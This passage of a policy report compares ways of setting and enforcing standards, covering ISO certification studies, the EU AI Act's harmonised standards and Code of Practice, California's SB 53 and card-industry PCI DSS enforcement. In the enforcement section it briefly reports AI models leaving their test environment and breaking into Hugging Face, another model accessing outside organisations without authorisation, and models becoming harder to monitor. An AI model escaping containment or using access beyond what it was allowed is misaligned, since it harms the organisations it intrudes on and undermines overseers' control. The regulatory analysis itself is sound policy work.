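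The results for ISO 14001 are more relevant to safety because pollution harms people outside the company. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities with ISO 14001 certificates complied with the law better than others, even after statistical adjustments for the kinds of facility that chose to join. The law already limited these facilities' pollution, and government inspectors could fine them. A certified AI developer often has no comparable legal limit, so its management system may have fewer clear targets to meet.

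Interviews inside certified companies give a less favourable picture. *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001: A Rational Myth?* (Boiral, 2007) examined nine certified organisations in Canada and found much ceremonial behaviour, including documentation that had little connection with daily work. Nine cases are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that an organisation can pass an audit without changing much, which averages across thousands of facilities would hide.

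*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested whether the way auditors are paid affects their reports. It involved 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to undergo pollution audits. In the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also received bonuses for accuracy.

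Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The study covered emissions measurements, not management systems, and it cannot separate the effects of the individual changes. But certifiers of 42001 have the same conflict of interest. An AI standards body could copy the arrangement by collecting fees from developers, assigning auditors itself and repeating a sample of their tests. This requires something that can be measured again, and a company's commitment to responsible AI is harder to measure than a plant's emissions.

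### Standards for testing AI

SC 42 has begun to write standards for testing AI. In 2025 it published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which adapts general software testing methods to AI. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, it includes plans for testing the riskiest behaviours first, checks on data, and measures of how much of a system the tests have covered. SC 42 has also started work on a part about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

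Another part, 42119-3, covers verification and validation with simulation and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a system. It was still a draft in 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). ISO/IEC had registered a project with an identically worded scope, under a different number, in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT (ISO/IEC, 2022).

These documents would give an auditor more to examine than 42001 does. However, they are technical specifications, a type of document that ISO and IEC can publish before they have enough agreement for a full standard. They describe how to test a model but do not specify how dangerous it may be before its developer must hold it back.

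NIST, the US standards agency, has tried to speed up the early stages. In its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025, it collects comments, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a private standards body as a starting point. In July 2025 it published an outline for one of the first subjects, the testing and evaluation of AI. Starting with a full draft can save a committee months of preparation, but the draft still has to go through the same votes.

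In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also tests models, released a more specific draft, NIST AI 800-2. It recommends practices for choosing and running automated benchmarks of language models and reporting the results. Following it could make two laboratories' scores easier to compare. The draft is voluntary, like NIST's earlier AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST has matched clause by clause with the final draft of 42001.

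Private groups can write standards faster by choosing a narrower subject. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents in businesses. But AIUC-1 contains no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so it does not provide the standard that frontier developers lack.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119

Software testers had protested against 29119, the series on which SC 42 based its testing specification. ISO, IEC and the engineering association IEEE published the first three parts, which cover testing concepts, processes and documentation, in September 2013. In August 2014 James Christie, a testing consultant and former auditor, criticised the series at a conference in New York. The International Society for Software Testing then launched a petition asking ISO to withdraw the three parts and stop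 work on the next two. More than a thousand people signed it.

The petitioners argued that 29119 lacked the consensus that ISO's own rules required, because many professional testers opposed it. Critics also thought it would make testers spend time on plans and reports instead of looking for faults. Many of them belonged to the "context-driven" school, which holds that good testing practice depends on the project, so a team building a mobile game needs different methods from a team building a pacemaker. Christie added that consultants and training companies could profit from a standard that customers felt obliged to demand, even if it did not improve the software.

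Stuart Reid, who led the working group, replied that the standard was voluntary and that its authors were volunteers. National bodies had commented on the drafts and approved them, and any tester could have applied to take part. Companies could tailor the processes to their needs and claim conformity with only the parts they chose. The series included examples for teams that work in short cycles with little documentation.

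Both sides were partly right about consensus. The working group had followed the procedure, under which national bodies vote and objections count if someone raises them in a committee. But most testers had never heard of those committees and had to buy the documents to find out what they contained. Calling the standard "voluntary" was also less reassuring than it seemed, since a tester whose client writes 29119 into a contract has little choice but to follow it.

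ISO did not withdraw the standard. It published the fourth and fifth parts in 2015 and 2016, and revised editions of the first four in 2021 and 2022. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which runs the largest certification scheme for testers, refers to the series in its basic syllabus. It is hard to tell how many companies follow 29119, because ISO's certificate survey covers only management-system standards and a company can declare its own conformity without reporting it to anyone.

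## How European and Californian law relies on AI standards

A client can make a testing standard binding on one supplier by contract, and a legislature can do something similar for a whole market. The European Union and California have both passed laws that rely on AI standards. EU law gives a legal advantage to companies that follow particular standards, which private bodies write at the European Commission's request. California requires the largest developers to publish how they use standards and best practices, but lets them choose which ones.

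### From a broad requirement to a presumption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places many of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. The Act requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure, since a lift and a program that ranks job applicants need different ones. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, are meant to supply the missing detail. The process has five steps:

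1. The law states a requirement in general terms.
2. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
3. Their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), set up in June 2021 to work on AI, drafts the standard. The national bodies collect public comments and vote.
4. The Commission compares the finished text with the law and with its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
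5. A provider that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The European Commission dates this division of labour to 1985, when the EU began to limit product laws to essential requirements and leave technical details to standards. The European Parliament and member states can still object to a standard after the Commission cites it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

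Following a standard is voluntary, but ignoring it can be expensive. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants. If it follows a cited standard on data quality, an authority that doubts its data has to show where the company falls short. If it uses its own method, it has to convince the authority that the method satisfies the law. A provider of biometric identification must also hire an outside assessor unless it has applied harmonised standards, whereas most providers of high-risk systems assess their own conformity.

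### One standard from draft to citation

EN 18286 was the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. It sets requirements for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act makes compulsory for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard of similar scope, but rejected it because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include losing a customer or releasing a product late, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with the Act.

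*The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that quality in the draft, prEN 18286, means complying with regulation and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas older quality standards aim to satisfy customers. A maker of medical devices can add the new controls to the quality system it already has.

| Date | Stage of EN 18286 |
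|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| 30 October 2025 | The public enquiry on prEN 18286 opens |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 30 July 2026 | They announce its publication |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

iTeh Standards' catalogue record *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates of adoption and citation. CMS gives 27 December 2025 as the closing date of the enquiry, while Lumenova AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software, gives 22 January 2026. The German standards body took comments on its own bilingual edition until April.

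It took 41 months to get from the request to a standard with legal effect. That standard, EN 18286, supports a presumption of conformity only for the quality management system, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in announcing that it "changes everything". The company selling recruitment software would still have to show by other means that its data, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity were adequate. None of these duties applies until December 2027.

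According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, EN 18286 was then the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the others were still in development. One of these, the cybersecurity standard, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its planned publication date as January 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 documents published by JTC 21 and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports, on subjects such as the environmental sustainability of AI, that do not give a presumption of conformity.

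### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. When JTC 21 missed that date, the Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, and the committee missed that one too.

The subject matter was part of the problem. Standards for toys or machines deal mainly with physical hazards, which engineers can measure. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including these rights in product-safety law might seem a new challenge. A committee writing a standard for recruitment software, for example, has to define fairness in a way that a company can test.

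In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards against a checklist the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and for repeatable tests with objective results. The officials found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work.

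By then the high-risk duties were less than a year away. The EU responded by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that entered into force on 27 July. Its introductory text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that delays to standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
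|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act already provided a fallback for missing standards. Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. Providers that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

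In February 2026, with both deadlines long past, the Commission said it had no plans to use this power. It preferred to support JTC 21 and possibly fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. One practical reason was that the Commission would have had to find the technical expertise that JTC 21 already had. Another was that companies might have had to switch from the Commission's text to JTC 21's soon afterwards.

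But a private committee's lateness postponed a public law by up to 16 months. Nothing suggests that JTC 21's members stalled deliberately, and many companies wanted the standards so they would know what to do. Still, a company that wants to avoid the duties benefits from each missed deadline. A standards body for frontier AI could remove that benefit by keeping a simple default text ready to take effect whenever a committee ran late.

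### Who sits on the committee and who pays

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission said, when asked, that it had no official statistics on how many committee members represented industry, consultancies, public bodies and civil society. The committee's online membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

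The best available figure comes from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent to members in March 2025. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is only weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission did not report how many experts answered, and an "independent" may be a consultant with technology companies as clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, which depends, as at ISO, on who can afford to take part regularly.

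As at ISO, employers generally bear the cost of their experts' time. To balance this, the EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
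| ECOS | Environmental groups | €0.83 million |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €0.37 million |

The total of about €4.2 million a year has to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. But the money has bought some influence. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. ECOS mostly just follows the AI work.

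The Commission also has seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the unit of its AI Office that supervises compliance with the Act. They explain the law and point out problems but do not vote or draft.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, and that JTC 21 would lose much of its technical knowledge. That is a good argument against banning experts with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to publishing the names of their employers.

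### Free access to standards with legal effect

The dispute over secrecy grew out of two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a case about building stone in Ireland, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. This was awkward because people normally had to pay to read the standards.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling, finding that an "overriding public interest" justified disclosure (Euronews, 2024). People need to be able to read a rule that has legal effect, if only to check whether a product complies with it. The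 Court did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that are part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of the law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that view, anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 since October 2026, but not earlier, while companies could still influence its wording. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a web page from the German standards body DIN, listed the draft at €149.80 and up.

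In April 2026, the European Ombudsman pointed out to the Commission that the ruling also did not settle whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants. The Ombudsman's decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

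Free access also weakens the business model of Europe's national standards bodies, which sell standards as ISO does.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of the standards the Commission has requested is for general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide these models have had separate duties under the AI Act. They must document their models and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider's further duties include testing it, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations.

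As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on these duties. A voluntary Code of Practice serves in their place. According to IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, independent experts prepared the Code in a process open to many interested groups. Thirteen experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants commented. They finished in July 2025, less than a year after starting, while JTC 21 was missing its second deadline. The Code was quicker partly because a small group wrote it and no national bodies had to vote on it.

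The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and requires their providers to write a framework describing how they will identify, assess and reduce such risks. Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. In a large company, these might go to a board committee, the head of a model team, a central risk department and the internal auditors. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

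The commitment is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001's general instruction to assign responsibilities, but it still concerns how a company is run. Fifteen months after the Code appeared, the Commission published a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for this one commitment. Writing the Code quickly had postponed some of the work of defining its terms.

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. A later European Commission list names 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

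Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Meta avoided the Code's specific commitments, but the Act's underlying legal duties still apply to it.

Signing the EU code of practice gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act directs the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But according to the European Parliament's note, only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. A signatory that follows the whole Code could still breach the Act.

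### The first year of compliance and enforcement

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not fine a provider that ignored its duties. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and restrict a model's availability. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion, and one with a turnover of €200 million could owe up to €15 million.

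The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office already had a difficult case, since OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission has since opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and separate channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on the models.

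In October Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office acted because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Both companies had signed the Code, but that alone had not given the regulator the information it wanted. The requests are not findings that either company broke the law.

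Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree on whether the Act covers the incidents at all. One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when a dangerous model may first escape its developer's control. If the exemption applies here, the EU cannot impose its large fine for some of the accidents that matter most.

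By late November the Commission was still gathering facts, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It had asked follow-up questions about how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, as well as about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers called for the full range of penalties if necessary. They also urged the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

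Enforcement of the high-risk rules will depend more on national authorities, and many member states were also late in notifying the Commission about theirs. They had until August 2025 to say which authority would act as their single point of contact, but Gao cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

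These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and agreed industry best practices. It must also cover how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The law does not name a particular standard or assign a committee to write one.

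| | EU harmonised standards | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models | Frontier models |
| Who writes the details | JTC 21 | Independent experts | Each developer |
| Benefit of following them | Presumption of conformity | Recognised way to show compliance | None beyond avoiding a penalty |
| Who enforces the law | Mainly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general |
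| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Governments know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules, but waiting could allow serious harm. The law therefore trusts developers to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. What California learns can inform stricter rules later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

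This avoids the EU's problem of waiting for a committee, because a developer can adopt a new test method as soon as it appears and update its framework. But developers may avoid making precise promises. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to follow NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, and to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a test of hacking ability. Another developer writes that it "considers relevant standards where appropriate". If both release a dangerous model without testing it properly, the attorney general can quote the first developer's promise against it but has much less to use against the second.

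A $1 million penalty also matters little to a company with billions in revenue. Such a company probably faces more pressure from publicity, from customers who read the frameworks, and from courts that might treat the frameworks as evidence of what a careful developer does. Those pressures, too, work better when the company has made a specific promise.

A year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie report still treated basic questions about implementing it as open, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also concluded that California needed a stronger supply of evaluators and assessors.

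## Payment cards: a software security standard enforced by contract

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies enforce a security standard mainly through private contracts, whereas the EU and California leave it to public authorities to penalise AI developers. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) specifies how any business that stores, processes or transmits card data must protect it. A shop that ignores the standard can be fined and, as a last resort, lose the ability to take cards.

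### Twelve headings and hundreds of tests

Visa released the first version of the standard in December 2004, and the *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) counts 11 updates since then. The report is by Verizon, a US telecoms company that sells assessments against the standard. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Founding Members*, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the council in 2006 to run the standard, and they own and govern it equally. Merchants, banks and technology companies can pay to join the council and comment on drafts. The council also charges for training and approving assessors, but the standard itself is free. Merchants pay to secure their own systems and to prove that they have done so.

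The version that applied until 2024 had 252 detailed requirements and 440 test procedures under 12 headings, according to Verizon's *State of compliance*. For example, a merchant must change the default passwords on new equipment, hide part of each card number when displaying it, and scan its network for weaknesses every quarter. An assessor can check whether the scans took place. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a company largely chooses its own tests and pass marks.

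The council published version 4.0 in March 2022 and gave companies two years to switch, with a third year for some of the new requirements. The document grew from 139 to 360 pages, mainly because of added guidance. The new version lets a company use its own method to meet a requirement if it can show that the method achieves the same purpose.

### From card brand to bank to merchant

A shop normally signs a contract with an acquirer, a bank that processes card payments for merchants, rather than with Visa or Mastercard. The acquirer has a contract with each card brand that obliges it to make its merchants comply with the standard. The PCI Security Standards Council's technology chief explained in *Council CTO on Verizon’s 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) that the council takes no part in enforcement.

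When a merchant fails to comply, the card brand fines the merchant's bank. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI* says that the bank must pay the fine and may not tell the merchant that Visa fined the merchant. But banks can recover the money by charging the merchant higher processing fees or fining it themselves, according to SecurityMetrics' *Visa PCI Enforcement Rules in 2015*.

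Every merchant has to follow the standard, but the proof required depends on its size. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* divides merchants into four levels:

| Level | Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year | Yearly check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire, in some cases with a qualified assessor |
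| 3 | More than 20,000 online, up to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 4 | All others | Self-assessment questionnaire, though Mastercard does not demand proof |

Even a Level 1 merchant can use one of its own employees as the assessor if the council has certified them. In 2009 Mastercard planned to make Level 2 merchants pay for outside assessments, but then made these optional, according to American Banker's *MasterCard Revises Level 2 Merchant PCI Measure*. Self-assessment keeps the scheme affordable for small shops, but a shop that doesn't understand its own network can easily answer the questions wrongly.

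The brands also reward merchants for using better technology. Visa excuses a merchant from proving its compliance each year if at least 75 percent of its transactions go through chip terminals or use certain other protections, which make stolen data less useful to thieves. The merchant must still follow the standard.

### What a breach could cost one retailer

Suppose a clothing chain handles 3 million Mastercard transactions a year, which puts it in Level 2. It fails to prove its compliance and ignores its bank's reminders. Under its *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), Mastercard can charge the bank up to $25,000 for the first violation in a calendar year, $50,000 for the second, $100,000 for the third and $200,000 for the fourth.

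Thieves then steal the details of 400,000 cards from the chain. The bank must notify Mastercard within 24 hours of learning of the theft. Mastercard can require the bank to hire an approved forensic investigator within 72 hours, and neither the bank nor the chain may alter the findings. The investigator finds that the chain violated three requirements of the standard.

| Possible charge to the bank | Calculation | Amount |
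|---|---|---|
| Four violations before the breach | $25,000 + $50,000 + $100,000 + $200,000 | $375,000 |
| Violations the investigator found | 3 × up to $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Replacing and monitoring cards | 400,000 × $5 | $2,000,000 |
| Total | | $2,675,000 |

The $5 is an assumption, since Mastercard sets the amount per card and may subtract a deductible. This money partly reimburses the banks that issued the cards. Mastercard would halve the charge if at least 75 percent of the chain's transactions had gone through chip terminals and the chain met several other conditions. At 95 percent, it would waive the charge.

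The bank has 30 days to appeal, for a non-refundable fee of $5,000. Mastercard decides the appeal itself, and its rules allow no further appeal. The bank can then pass the bill on to the chain if their contract permits. Mastercard may also move the chain to Level 1, and the chain has 180 days from the end of the investigation to prove full compliance.

If the chain still fails, it can lose its card account. Its bank may then enter it in MATCH, a Mastercard database of merchants whose accounts banks have closed. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, lists non-compliance with PCI DSS among the reasons a bank can give for an entry. Other banks can still accept a listed merchant, but many will be reluctant to.

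### How many companies stay compliant

Verizon collects draft reports that assessors prepare before a company's final yearly assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed a previous assessment, so the drafts show how many still had every control in place. The average gap is the share of required controls that were missing.

| Year | Fully compliant | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
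| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Compliance was lower before 2015. Verizon's first two reports found 22 and 21 percent of companies fully compliant, according to Inside Privacy's *Verizon Report Concludes That Industry's Compliance with PCI Standards Remains Low*. Verizon's 2015 report, which covered 2014, found that 80 percent failed their interim assessment, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions.

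Full compliance is a demanding measure, because a company that misses one control out of hundreds fails it. In 2023, one company in seven had every control in place, but companies lacked only 4.5 percent of controls on average. The most common weakness was regular security testing, which fewer than half of companies had fully in place.

Verizon attributes the fall in 2023 partly to the work of preparing for version 4.0. Its sample had also become very small. In 2020 it covered 173 assessments and 77,504 controls, or 448 controls per assessment. At that rate, the 15,680 controls in the 2022 data would come from 35 assessments, and the 29,120 in the 2023 data from 65. Verizon does not know what share of the world's assessments it sees and warns that its results are not representative. The results show that many companies let controls lapse between assessments, but they are too weak to establish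 a precise trend.

### Certified companies that lost card data

Heartland Payment Systems, then the sixth-largest US payment processor, disclosed a major breach in January 2009. Its assessors had certified it five years in a row, most recently in April 2008. The intruders entered its payment system in May, according to the company's statement in *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009).

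Visa removed Heartland and another breached processor, RBS WorldPay, from its list of compliant companies, as CU Times' *Visa Pulls Heartland From Security Standard Compliant List* (2009) reported. But Visa let Heartland keep processing payments under strict conditions and put it on probation for two years after it regained its certificate, according to Electronic Payments International. Cutting Heartland off would have disrupted the many shops that relied on it. Heartland later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*.

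The US retailer Target suffered a similar breach in November and December 2013. Thieves stole 40 million card numbers, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) put the number of customers affected at up to 110 million. Target's finance chief told the Senate that the company had held a valid certificate as recently as September, Digital Transactions reported. Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to probe its network. The results, obtained by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), showed that an intruder inside the network could reach every cash register in every store. Target reported that the breach cost it $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

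### Can anyone test the card brands' defence?

After the Heartland breach, Visa asserted that no breached company had ever proved to be compliant when it was breached. Dissent (2009) asked in *Pointer*, a DataBreaches.net post, whether this was "a little revisionist history". Electronic Payments International suggested that Visa might have delisted the two processors to protect itself in future lawsuits.

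Some evidence supports Visa's position. Verizon investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that none of the victims was fully compliant at the time, according to its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017). If 40 percent of companies were compliant and thieves succeeded equally often against compliant and noncompliant companies, we would expect about 120 of the victims to have been compliant.

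However, the comparison is unfair, because investigators who know an attack succeeded will search much harder for a fault than routine assessors, who check a sample of systems. The standard has hundreds of requirements, so such a search might find a violation at almost any company. A fair test would examine breached and unbreached companies equally thoroughly, ideally without telling the examiners which were which.

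The brands could also publish more of what they know. Visa may waive its fines if a forensic investigation finds no violation before or during a breach, so its records should show whether any investigation has found this. Those records could be used to test the defence, but outsiders don't have them. Visa and Mastercard have kept secret even the lists of which assessors certified which merchants.

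Even if the brands are right, their defence implies that the certificate is less useful. A customer could not rely on it if Heartland stopped complying within weeks of its assessment or if the assessor missed a fault. The PCI Security Standards Council itself says that compliance shows the state of a company's defences only at one moment, and that some breaches begin in systems nobody assessed.

### Who should bear the cost

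Merchants have long complained that the card brands make them pay for weaknesses in the payment system itself. In 2007 the National Retail Federation, a US trade association, asked the brands to stop requiring shops to keep card numbers for settling disputes, because thieves could not steal numbers that shops didn't keep. Retailers also blamed US banks for issuing cards with magnetic stripes, which are easy to copy, long after European banks had moved to chips. *Senate hearings on data breach hint at a long road to remedy* (Cluckey, 2014) describes how the standards council and the trade groups for banks and retailers all shifted or avoided blame.

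Mastercard's rules partly support the complaint. Banks must follow either PCI DSS or ISO/IEC 27001 but do not have to prove that they do, while large merchants must prove their compliance. Mastercard also reserves the sole right to interpret its rules. But banks have to replace the cards when a careless merchant loses data, and if merchants paid none of that cost, they would have less reason to protect the data.

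Merchants can rarely challenge a fine directly, because the card network fines their bank. The shoe retailer Genesco tried in 2013 by suing Visa, which had collected more than $13 million from Genesco's banks over a breach. The banks had recovered the money from Genesco. Genesco argued that it had followed the standard and that the charges were unlawful penalties, and the companies eventually settled.

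### States that wrote the standard into law

Three US states turned parts of this private system into law. Minnesota acted first, in 2007, by prohibiting merchants from keeping security codes, PINs and full magnetic-stripe data after a bank approves a payment. A merchant that breaks this rule and suffers a breach must reimburse the banks for their reasonable costs.

Nevada went further in 2009 and required businesses that accept cards to follow the current version of PCI DSS. Businesses that comply are not liable for damages after a breach unless they were grossly negligent or caused it deliberately. Because the law refers to the current version, legislators don't have to amend it when the standard changes. But this also lets a council owned by five card companies change what Nevada businesses must do without a vote in the legislature.

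A 2010 Washington State law makes large merchants and processors pay for replacement cards if their carelessness leads to a breach. It exempts a company that passed a security assessment in the year before the breach, and nobody can later revoke the assessment to remove that exemption. Heartland would have had a defence under this rule, whereas Visa considered only whether Heartland was compliant when the breach occurred. The rule gives companies certainty about their liability and a strong reason to get certified, but it also protects a company that neglects its security after passing the assessment.

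### Who could hold the same position in AI?

PCI DSS works because few merchants can afford to refuse cards, and changing banks does not free them from the card brands' rules. The brands also want to limit fraud, which costs their banks money and makes customers wary. For AI, several kinds of company control something that developers need:

| Gatekeeper | What it could withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
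| Cloud providers | Computing power for training and running models | Some developers own data centres, and some providers own stakes in developers |
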